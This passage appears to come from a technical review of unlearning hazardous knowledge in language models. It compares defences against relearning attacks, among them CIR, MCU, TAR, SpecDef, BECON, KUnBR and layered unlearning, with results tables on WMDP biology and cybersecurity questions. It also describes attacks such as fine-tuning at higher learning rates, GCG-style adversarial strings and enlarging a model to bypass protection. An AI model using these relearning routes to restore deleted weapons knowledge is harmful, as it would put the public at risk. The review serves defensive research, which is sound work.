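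The paper introducing an earlier benchmark, BLUR, concluded that the topic of the retraining text determines how much deleted knowledge returns, with text close to the deleted subject restoring the most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found two faults in that comparison. BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set updated the weights more often. BLUR also measured recovery only at the end of the pass, although recovery could peak earlier. When the researchers gave every set the same number of updates and used the highest recovery score reached during training, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. A model that had unlearned Harry Potter recovered about as much from "lorem ipsum", a mock Latin filler text, as from passages about Harry Potter.

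The researchers then tested a different explanation, that the form of the sentences matters more than the subject. They had Llama 2 7B unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and tried to bring back the answers to one type of question, which gives an author's birthplace and date of birth and asks for the full name. They retrained on one of two sets:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born;
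- questions asking for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the deleted ones.

To measure how alike two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are in form, they used

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. Identical sentences score 1. The similarly worded questions averaged 0.45 against the deleted ones, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

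After all three deletion methods tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB), retraining on similarly worded questions about other authors restored more names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other authors brought the deleted names back after a few updates. The questions about the same authors restored nothing, even with long retraining and even though they contained the authors' names.

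It seems that the deletion mostly taught the model not to complete sentences of a certain form, and that retraining on sentences of that form undid this. The paper's remedy is to rewrite the forget set in many sentence forms before the deletion. This reduced recovery of the deleted knowledge, made the model forget faster and did less damage to its other abilities. The rewriting takes little extra work, and a developer could add it to any round of the loop.

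This approach is unlikely to be enough for hazardous knowledge. The main experiments tested single-name answers about invented authors, and the birthday results showed a weakness in using invented authors. In earlier work, Deeb and Roger deleted facts in one format and retrained the model in another, and nearly all the facts came back.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked inside the model for the reason retraining restores unlearned knowledge. They recorded the internal signals of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and found the principal components, the directions in which those signals vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed the signals mainly along the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change,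 but much less of the change along the minor components.

For component $k$, let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the signals along it. After $T_r$ steps of retraining, the share of the deletion's effect that retraining has reversed is roughly

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose retraining has gone on long enough to reverse 99% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed under 5%. The derivation treats the network as nearly linear and assumes that the attacker's data resembles the forget set, so it is a guide to the pattern and can't guarantee anything.

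Xiao and colleagues think the dominant components carry features that many texts share, including topic and sentence structure. This would explain why similar wording helps an attacker so much. Harmless sentences with the same form as hazardous ones would use the same components, so training on the harmless sentences would repair those components for the hazardous ones too.

### Deleting where the changes last

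If this account is right, a deletion should avoid the dominant components. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang introduced in 2025, does this by filtering the training updates. Before each change to the weights, it strips out the part that lies along the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues put the same idea into the loss. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), replaces the internal signal $\mathbf{h}$ with

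$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{minor}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}_0 \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_0 - (\mathbf{v}_1 \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_1 - \dots - (\mathbf{v}_{K-1} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_{K-1}$$

which subtracts the signal's average direction $\mathbf{v}_0$ and its $K-1$ most dominant components. The deletion then has little reason to change anything else but the minor ones.

Both methods need a deletion loss. Xiao and colleagues used RMU and MLP Breaking, which trains the MLPs until their output on forget-set text is at right angles to their original output. They tested every combination with Deeb and Roger's held-out design, on a further filtered version of the same WMDP questions. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

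| Method | Cybersecurity, after deletion | Cybersecurity, after retraining | Biology, after deletion | Biology, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU, MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU, CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU, CIR, MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking, MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
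| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

These results are much better than those of 2024. With MLP Breaking and both additions, retraining left the biology score at 26.4%, about chance, and the general knowledge score fell by less than a point. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU helps mainly when combined with it.

MCU's contribution to the best combination is less certain. The combination differs from CIR alone by 5.6 points in cybersecurity and 3.3 in biology, but these differences could be partly noise because the held-out sets are small. A fifth of all 785 questions would be only 157, before the extra filtering and the split by subject. The differences are in the same direction for the dates of 20th-century events and for two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, which makes a real effect more likely.

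The number of components left alone, $K$, also matters. With $K$ set to 4 or more, the biology score stayed at or below 26.4% after retraining, but with $K$ set to 2 it rose to 36.7%, worse than CIR without MCU. A developer would have to run the retraining test to find a good value.

### Making retraining fail

Other researchers have tried to stop retraining from restoring the deleted knowledge. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). While deleting the knowledge, the developer repeatedly retrains the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the weights to be released so that this retraining has as little effect as possible.

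The developer can simulate only some of the ways people retrain models, and an attacker can use another. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's own paper found it vulnerable to a common type of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of weights. They also tested RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal signals on harmful text. After trying a wide range of learning rates, they recovered as much by retraining the RepNoise model as by retraining the original.

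Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten defences in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026) by retraining protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five learning rates. They stopped each run when the score on WMDP's biology questions passed 60%, or after about 500 steps. NPO-SAM is a version of NPO meant to keep small changes in the weights from undoing the deletion.

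| Method | Before retraining | Lowest learning rate | Second lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | 44.4 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5 | 45.6 | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| SimNPO | 33.7 | 49.9 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6 | 61.3 | 63.1 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 65.1 |
| RR | 25.1 | 59.5 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
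| ELM | 20.4 | 60.7 | 63.5 | 67.1 |
| No deletion | 48.2 | 60.7 | 65.1 | 60.9 |

At the lowest rate, TAR's score rose by less than two points in about 500 steps, and a developer who tested only that rate would have released the model with some confidence. At the next rate up, the score passed 60% after about 126 steps on average. Every method in the table had failed by the third-lowest rate. The tenth defence, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous text out of its training data, was tested at two rates and failed only at the higher one.

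In the last row of the table, retraining took even the untouched model from 48.2% to over 60%, so part of the rise in the other rows must be new learning or practice with the test. This makes the results less useful for judging how much knowledge each model had kept. But an attacker wouldn't care whether the knowledge was recovered or newly learned, and the results still support the conclusion that none of these defences reliably stops retraining.

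CIR was not among the ten, and MCU appeared three months later. If the two methods really remove facts, retraining should not bring back the held-out facts at any learning rate. Combining a sweep like this one with held-out questions would be a good way to test that.

### Steep and flat landscapes

Rosati and colleagues traced the role of the learning rate to the shape of the loss. It helps to picture the loss as a landscape in which training walks downhill. Where the ground curves sharply, large steps overshoot the valley. For the simplest kind of training, a step lowers the loss only if the learning rate $\eta$ satisfies

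$$0 < \eta < \frac{2}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in any direction. A defender who makes $\sigma_{\max}$ enormous therefore forces the attacker to use tiny steps.

Their own method, SpecDef, does this directly. It multiplies some of the numbers that determine the curvature and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output, so the model answers as before. Any learning rate low enough to be stable is then too low to change the model usefully. They applied a strong version to the model unlearned with ELM, which had passed 60% at all five learning rates without it. The model then broke down within ten steps at every rate, and its biology score stayed below 20%.

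SpecDef protects the weights without deleting anything from them, so any knowledge ELM left behind is still there. Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands the protection can restore normal training by enlarging the model, and that the resources needed grow only in proportion to the added size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, including their own.

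Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, published in November, argue that curvature is only half the matter. Earlier work on immunization, the name for defences that make a model hard to retrain towards harm, relied on a result about how close training gets to its goal $\theta^*$ after $t$ steps:

$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2$$

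Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the gentlest curvature. If the sharpest curvature is 100 times the gentlest, the right-hand side is still 37% of its starting value after 100 steps. But the right-hand side is only an upper limit on the remaining distance. The actual distance can be much smaller, especially if the slope at the starting point is steep.

BECON therefore also flattens the loss landscape around the released weights. It penalises the model whenever one small step of training on harmful data would noticeably improve its performance on that data. In a test of harmful fine-tuning, this flattening helped far more than the change in curvature did, and the two together worked best.

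Nguyen and colleagues tested the unlearning method NPO with and without BECON on Zephyr-7B. After three passes through the retraining data, the model's biology score rose from 26% to 51% without BECON and stayed at 26% with it. With 60 retraining examples, the score reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

The retraining data came from the forget set, with no held-out facts. This is in one way a demanding test of a defence, because the attacker can reteach the deleted material. But it can't show whether the knowledge is gone, since BECON is designed to slow both recovery and new learning. Sixty examples is also little data for an attacker.

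In a separate experiment with larger budgets, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B to comply with harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of its replies that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

| Passes through the data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

Raising the learning rate had a similar effect, taking BECON from about 1% to 54.5%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, and they suspect that current defences for open-weight models share this limit. The delay is considerable for a careless user or an impatient attacker, but someone determined to misuse a downloaded model can train for longer.

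A defence that holds only at certain fine-tuning settings is more useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company chooses the learning rate and the number of passes. Nguyen and colleagues simulated this with a customer who submits 1,000 maths examples, a fifth of them replaced by harmful ones. With BECON, 3.7% of replies were harmful, compared with 23.9% without it. The experiment measured willingness to answer, not hazardous knowledge, but control over the settings should also help with unlearning.

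## Does repeating the loop remove more?

A second round removes more knowledge only if its test can detect what the first deletion missed. Nobody knows exactly what a deletion misses in a large language model, so it helps to start with a loop small enough to work through by hand.

### A loop with four numbers

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method for removing a single attribute, such as gender, from the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words and texts. INLP relies on linear classifiers, which multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and check whether the total is above a threshold.

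1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Treat its weights as a direction $\mathbf{w}$, and delete from every list the part that lies along that direction.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than chance.

Deleting a direction means multiplying each list by the matrix

$$P_{\mathbf{w}} = I - \frac{\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^{\top}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}$$

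where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged. Arditi and Chughtai used the same operation to cancel RMU's junk.

Suppose a model represents each person by four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$. The attribute $z$ is $+1$ for half the people and $-1$ for the other half, and the numbers depend on it as follows:

- $x_1$ is $z$ plus random noise, so the averages of the two groups differ by 2.
- $x_2$ is half of $x_1$ plus some noise of its own, so the averages differ by 1.
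- $x_3$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $x_4$ is $z$ times $x_3$. Both average zero in each group, but their product is always $z$.

The difference between the two groups' averages is therefore $(2, 1, 0, 0)$. If the noise gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the loop runs like this:

| Round | What the classifier uses | Accuracy | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
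| 1 | $x_1$ | 84% | $(0, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ |
| 2 | $x_2$ | 69% | $(0, 0, x_3, x_4)$ |
| 3 | Nothing | 50% | $(0, 0, x_3, x_4)$ |

The first classifier does not use $x_2$, because $x_2$ is only a noisy copy of $x_1$ and adds no information. Once $x_1$ is removed, $x_2$ becomes the best remaining predictor. *Null It Out* repeats the projection because several directions often carry part of the same information, so a new classifier can still beat chance after the first deletion.

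The loop stops after the third classifier fails, but the attribute is still recoverable because multiplying $x_3$ by $x_4$ always gives $z$. Further rounds wouldn't detect this, since they would only train more linear classifiers, which can't multiply their inputs.

A linear classifier could still classify 75% of people correctly if its line were drawn by hand to separate one of the four combinations of $x_3$ and $x_4$ from the other three. Ordinary training doesn't find that line, because it minimises an average loss on which the line does no better than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can sometimes rank one group above the other even when their averages are equal.

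A stronger probe can look for what the linear one misses. *Shielded Representations* (2023) keeps the loop but trains a small neural network in each round, then moves each list of numbers in the direction that most reduces the network's confidence. If $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the network's log-odds for the attribute, one step is

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} - \frac{f(\mathbf{x})}{\|\nabla f(\mathbf{x})\|^2}\,\nabla f(\mathbf{x})$$

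This reaches information that INLP can't, but it doesn't always remove all of it. If the network learned exactly the product $x_3 x_4$, each step would halve $x_3$ and $x_4$ without changing their signs, so the sign of the product would still reveal the attribute.

### Doing the linear job in one step

The second round in the example was needed only because the first deleted the wrong direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the groups' averages. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the representation less, although INLP did better on one test of bias.

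Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then found the best possible single step. Their formula provably stops every linear classifier from detecting the attribute, in the sense of lowering its loss, while changing the numbers as little as possible:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average list, and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together. The factor $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales the numbers so that they no longer vary together, $P$ picks out the direction correlated with the attribute, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for an attribute with two values.

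Applied to the example, the formula gives

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \left(0,\ x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1,\ x_3,\ x_4\right)$$

LEACE deletes $x_1$ and subtracts the part of $x_2$ that copies it. This leaves the noise in $x_2$, which is unrelated to the attribute and which INLP removed. If each person's label is known at the time of the edit, a version called Oracle LEACE can remove even less. It subtracts each group's average and keeps the remaining variation in all four numbers.

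None of these linear methods affects the product of $x_3$ and $x_4$, so INLP's extra rounds did not help remove a nonlinear attribute. They did help with a linear one, by making up for an imprecise first step.

No such formula exists for a language model's knowledge of virology, which is neither a single attribute nor labeled. Researchers who repeat deletion in language models have to choose which part of the process to repeat.

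### Dropping passages as the model forgets them

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learn while Unlearn*, repeat the test and use it to shrink the forget set. Their method, Iterative Contrastive Unlearning (ICU), targets private text that a model has memorised word for word. A forget set has 128 passages, and each pass works like this:

1. For each passage, the developer finds the most similar text outside the forget set and uses it as retain data.
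2. The model trains on the forget passages with gradient ascent and on the similar texts in the ordinary way. A third term in the loss keeps its predictions on the similar texts close to those of the original model.
3. The model receives the first 50 tokens of each forget passage and writes a continuation.
4. Two automatic scores compare the continuation with the real one. BLEU counts shared runs of words, and BERTScore measures similarity of meaning.
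5. If BLEU is below 0.01 and BERTScore is below 0.3, the passage counts as forgotten and drops out of later passes.

Training ends when the model's average scores on two further measures of memorisation fall below fixed limits. Tang and colleagues tested this method on three sizes of GPT-Neo, an early open-weight model. The table gives their results for the middle size, averaged over five forget sets. The extraction score measures how much of a passage's wording the model reproduces when given earlier parts of it, and memorisation is the share of tokens it predicts correctly. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

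| Method | Extraction (%) | Memorisation (%) | Perplexity | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.2 | 92.3 | 18.7 | |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.8 | 8.1 | above 10,000 | 2.0 |
| LLMU | 4.4 | 63.3 | 25.7 | 8.0 |
| ICU | 4.7 | 51.3 | 19.3 | 29.2 |

ICU took more than three times as many passes as LLMU and did much less damage to the model, with a similar extraction score. It is unclear how much the filter contributed to this result, because the paper's ablation study doesn't test ICU without it. The study removes each of the two loss terms that protect the model, and both help.

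The filter is also meant to prevent unnecessary deletion, so it doesn't test whether more rounds remove more knowledge. Its extraction test is very weak because it always gives the model the passage's exact opening and counts a different continuation as forgetting.

One of the paper's examples shows that a model can change its continuation of a passage without forgetting the facts in it. The passage advertised a technology event in New York. After five passes, the model still reproduced it word for word. After nine, the wording was different and the event had moved to California, but the output still included the event's name. Only the final version of the model left the name out. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mostly detect direct memorisation, and that a model might still infer what it has supposedly forgotten. This limitation matters more for hazardous knowledge than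 for private text, because an attacker doesn't need the source's exact wording.

### Searching for what the model knows

The find step can be repeated as well. *Reveal and Release*, whose forget set comes from the model itself, searches for the instructions that draw out the most useful material. A small neural network learns to predict which instructions will score well, tries the promising ones, and updates its predictions. The score combines relevance $\tau$, which is how strongly the output shows the unwanted behaviour, with diversity $v$, which is how much it adds to the outputs already collected:

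$$\text{Score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two. A low value of either lowers the whole score, so an instruction that keeps producing the same highly toxic sentence scores poorly. After each search, the outputs of the best instruction are added to the forget set, and the next search looks for an instruction whose outputs differ from them.

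In the toxicity experiment, three searches found an instruction to give a toxic and insulting response, worded slightly differently each time. Most of the variety probably came from the tens of thousands of prompts that the researchers combined with the instruction.

The generated data still worked better than external data. The researchers trained modules on each kind of data and subtracted them from Llama 3 8B. At matched toxicity, the model's perplexity was 7.8 with its own text and 10.4 with the external text, probably because the external text also contained material unrelated to how the model produces toxic language, and subtracting it did needless damage.

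The full method also did well on two other tasks. In one, the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 69.3% to 0.3%, while its score on school maths fell from 74.4% to 65.1%. In the other, the model's score for picking out people's names in a text fell from 0.54 to 0.14, while its scores for places, dates, organisations and concepts stayed about the same or improved.

The evaluations didn't include adversarial questions or retraining, so the low scores could reflect suppression rather than removal. Applying the method to weapons would also require an automatic measure of relevance, which the paper calls a mild assumption. That assumption is mild for toxicity, because software can score insults, and for programming, because a computer can run the code, but no equally simple check can determine whether a paragraph of virology is accurate and dangerous. The search also can't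 collect knowledge that no instruction brings out, which may include knowledge that an earlier round suppressed.

### Putting layers back into the original model

The strongest evidence that repetition can remove more knowledge comes from a method that repeatedly returns to the original weights. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2026), Guo, Wen and colleagues start from the idea that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers", which stop the model from giving the answer while other layers keep the knowledge.

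Cover layers also make further training ineffective. An update changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would affect the loss. If a cover layer blocks the answer, changing the weights that store the knowledge behind it has little effect on the loss, so a second round of the same training leaves them mostly unchanged.

Their method, KUnBR, gets around this as follows:

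1. Run gradient ascent with a retain term on the whole model, as a warm-up.
2. Estimate how much target knowledge each layer holds, and group neighbouring layers into blocks.
3. Take one of the highest-scoring blocks from the unlearned model and put it into the original model, in the same position.
4. Freeze every other layer and run the deletion again, so that only the transplanted block can change.
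5. Return the block to the unlearned model, and repeat with the next one.

The original model has no cover layer between the block and the answer, so training can lower the forget loss only by changing the block itself.

The estimate in the second step uses the size of the gradients. For a layer $l$ with weights $\theta_l$,

$$K_l = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\left\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\big(-\log p(y \mid x;\theta)\big)\right\|_1\right]$$

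where the double bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. A large $K_l$ shows that the answer is sensitive to the layer's weights, which isn't quite the same as showing that the layer stores the answer. The researchers ran into this themselves. The last two layers had very large gradients, and they excluded these layers on the grounds that the gradients probably came from producing the output.

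They then ran Deeb and Roger's held-out relearning test. These are the results on WMDP for Llama 3 8B, whose original score was 65.6%:

| Method | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.9 |
| NPO | 35.6 | 58.4 |
| Warm-up alone | 30.5 | 62.4 |
| Re-insertion alone | 29.9 | 56.6 |
| KUnBR, with both | 29.2 | 38.8 |

The warm-up and the full method use the same kind of loss, and their scores are nearly identical before retraining but 24 points apart afterward. The extra rounds evidently removed knowledge, or at least buried it much deeper, which the ordinary test could not show. They also took little time. On a smaller task, KUnBR took 17 minutes, compared with 20 for the warm-up method run on its own.

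KUnBR's results are less impressive elsewhere. On Zephyr-7B, its WMDP score rose from 23.6% to 42.7% after retraining, not far below the NPO model's 49.7%. The paper says KUnBR regained the least on all four datasets with Llama 3, but in its figures NPO regained less on the MMLU questions and the same amount on invented birthdays.

KUnBR is also sensitive to its settings. On questions about the dates of events, the score after retraining ranged from 15.2% to 50.0%, depending on the number of blocks and the share of them selected. The scores varied erratically with these settings, so a developer would have to find good ones by trial and error. A single deletion that avoids the dominant components, like the best combination that Xiao and colleagues tested, seems to resist retraining at least as well, although the two studies used different questions.

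### Training against an attacker

The methods described so far test the model between deletions. Another approach attacks the model during deletion, so that it trains against an attack at every step. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2025), Yuan, Jin and colleagues first built the attack and then a defence against it.

Their Dynamic Unlearning Attack adapts GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 as an automated attack on refusals. The adapted version looks for a single string of characters that makes an unlearned model more likely to give the right answer when added to a range of questions. The researchers tried it on ten copies of Llama 3 8B, each of which had unlearned a different real-world subject with NPO. They varied what the attacker knew:

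- the exact test questions;
- the deleted subject, but not the questions;
- only questions about other subjects.

They also found that strings developed on the unlearned model and strings developed on the original worked almost equally well. Withholding the unlearned weights therefore gives little protection if the original model is public.

According to the paper's abstract, the attack recovered knowledge in 55.2% of the questions, but the experiments instead measure ROUGE-L recall, which is how much of the right answer's wording appears in the reply. The attack raised recall by at most 15.25 points over asking plainly. If the 55.2% is on the same scale, asking plainly already recovered about 40%. The largest gains also came when the attacker had the test questions, and a string tuned to their answers could itself supply part of those answers. Without the test questions, the attack worked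 less well but still beat a fixed set of disguised questions written by GPT-4.

A search like this is too slow to run at every training step. Yuan and colleagues therefore moved the attack from the prompt to the model's internal signals, on the reasoning that any adversarial prompt must work by changing those signals. In latent adversarial unlearning, the attacker adds a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ directly to the residual stream:

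$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\min_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\| \le \kappa} \mathcal{L}\Big(\pi_{\theta_2}\big(\pi_{\theta_1}(x) + \boldsymbol{\delta}\big),\, y\Big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the deleted answer $y$, $\pi_{\theta_1}$ is the layers before the vector, and $\pi_{\theta_2}$ is the layers after it. The inner part finds the vector, of size at most $\kappa$, that best brings the answer back. The outer part changes the weights to make the answer unlikely even with that vector added. The researchers added the vector at layer 4, improved it for six steps on each batch of texts, and then updated the weights once.

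The table shows how this affected Llama 3 8B's ROUGE-L scores. The neighbouring facts are closely related to the deleted ones, but the model was supposed to keep them.

| Method | Deleted facts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent with attacker | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO with attacker | 15.5 | 63.3 |

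Training against the attacker made NPO's deletion much more thorough, but lowered the score on neighbouring facts by about 12 points. The improvement also carried over to real prompts. When the researchers reran the Dynamic Unlearning Attack, it raised the ordinary NPO model's score by nearly twice as much as it raised the score of the model trained against vectors. This is good evidence because the defence was not trained on the attack's strings.

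A stronger attacker didn't always produce a better defence. As the researchers optimised the attacking vector for more steps, forgetting got better and then worse. Even a random vector with no optimisation helped somewhat, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from deleting under noisy conditions. Vectors added late in the network made little difference.

Yuan and colleagues tested the result by questioning the model, not by retraining it. TAR, which similarly includes a retraining attacker in the deletion process, still failed against retraining at higher learning rates.

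### Deleting in overlapping stages

If one mechanism blocks all the deleted facts, an attacker who disables it on a few facts gets the rest back too. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, try to make the model build several. They divide the forget set into parts, called folds, and delete them in stages that overlap. With three folds, A, B and C, the stages are:

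1. Delete A, and train the model to keep B and C.
2. Delete A and B, and train it to keep C.
3. Delete all three.

For $k$ folds $F_1, \dots, F_k$ and a retain set $R$, stage $i$ applies an ordinary unlearning method $\mathcal{U}$ to the weights from the stage before:

$$\theta_i = \mathcal{U}\big(\theta_{i-1},\ F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i,\ R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k\big)$$

The first stage has to block A specifically rather than the whole subject, because the model must still answer questions on B and C. Later stages add blocks that cover more folds. If an attacker retrains the model on B, every block that covers B should fail, but the block that covers only A should survive.

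This predicts protection in one direction, which the researchers found in a toy classification task with two folds. Retraining on B brought accuracy on A back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Retraining on A restored accuracy on B almost completely in both cases.

They then deleted the knowledge WMDP tests from Zephyr-7B with RMU and SimNPO, with and without layers. The table gives the percentage of questions in one fold that the model answered correctly after retraining on questions from another.

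| Retrained on | Scored on | RMU | Layered RMU | SimNPO | Layered SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 54 | 42 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 54 | 40 |
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 52 | 42 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 48 | 45 |

With RMU, layering helped greatly when the attacker had fold C and wanted fold A, where accuracy stayed at 26%, about chance. When the attacker started from fold A, layering made no difference or did slight harm. The average over the six rows fell by only 4 points. With SimNPO, layering helped in both directions, and the average fell by 9 points.

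A developer can't choose which facts an attacker will start from, so it would probably make the most sense to put the most dangerous material in the first fold, where the one-way barrier protects it most. But the researchers assigned questions to folds at random, so it's unclear whether the method would work as well with folds sorted by danger. They found less leakage between distinct groups in the toy task, which is mildly encouraging.

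Layered unlearning resembles a loop that adds new material to its forget set in every round, but it needs the later folds at the start because the first stage trains the model to keep them. A developer who discovers gaps by testing doesn't have those folds yet. They could still collect everything that several rounds of testing exposed, return to the original model, and delete that material in layers. The number of folds would have to stay small, because the model must learn to distinguish every pair of folds, and Qian and colleagues report that each stage already needs careful tuning.

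### Where repetition fails

Repeating the loop can improve results on its own test without removing more knowledge. When Qian and colleagues attacked their models by retraining them on multiple-choice questions, layering lowered RMU's average recovery by 4 points. When they retrained on ordinary text about the same subjects instead, layering lowered it by less than 1 point. Scores on the first fold rose the most, from 31% to 44% when the attacker had fold B and from 26% to 36% with fold C. Layered SimNPO kept its advantage of about 9 points, so the weakness depends on the deletion method.

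The researchers noticed the difference between the two attacks only because the layered models resisted one. Both attacks worked well enough against ordinary unlearning that neither stood out. A developer who repeats the loop against a single attack may never learn that another works better, which is one reason to keep a final test out of the loop.

There is also more than one way to extract a fact. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned J. K. Rowling. It no longer answers when asked who wrote Harry Potter, but it names her when asked who created the magical world that includes Diagon Alley. The developer can add that question to the forget set and run another round. This works for similar questions if the deletion generalises to them, but a test can try only some of the many other ways to describe her. The copied number in the INLP example shows why a way to extract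 a fact may appear only after a round of deletion, since the weaker clue wasn't needed while the stronger one was available.

Finding these extra routes is a good reason to repeat the loop, but it is hard to tell when none are left. In the four-number example, the search seemed finished when the classifier failed, but the attribute was still there in full.

Later rounds can also achieve very little. *Reveal and Release* reports toxicity and perplexity after every step of its toxicity experiment, on the prompts most likely to provoke toxic replies:

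| Step | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.731 | 7.21 |
| First forget module subtracted | 0.342 | 7.81 |
| Retain module added | 0.469 | 6.87 |
| Second forget module subtracted | 0.305 | 7.55 |

The first subtraction accounts for about 91% of the total drop in toxicity. The rest of the loop made the model only slightly less toxic and slightly more fluent. In the programming task, the researchers compared rounds that each aimed to remove 90% of the ability with gentler rounds that aimed for 60%. The gentler version needed more rounds and reached about the same result. Repetition made the method less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, but it didn't remove more of the ability.

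The loss itself causes some of this stalling. NPO's updates shrink as the forget set becomes less probable than it was under a reference model, so a second round with the same forget set and reference starts with small updates. A developer could make them larger again by using the model at the start of the new round as the reference. But that would only make the same text less probable, and the cover layers that Guo and colleagues describe would still hide any knowledge behind them.

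A more serious problem, shown in the third row of the table, is that adding the retain module, which was meant to repair the model's general ability, undid about a third of the first deletion. The researchers had measured the overlap between the retain and forget modules and found them almost at right angles, so they expected no interference. The modules interfered anyway, presumably because changes to different weights can still affect the same behaviour.

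A repair step can restore deleted knowledge, so it is in effect an unintended relearning test. In the toy networks of Kodama and colleagues, training on the other clauses often brought a deleted clause back, and the loops for language models usually include training on retain data in every round. The second subtraction in *Reveal and Release* removed the toxicity that had returned, because it had the same target as the first. If each round has a new target, later rounds don't remove what has returned. ICU runs a similar risk when its filter drops a passage from the forget set, because later updates could bring the passage back and ICU would not delete it again.

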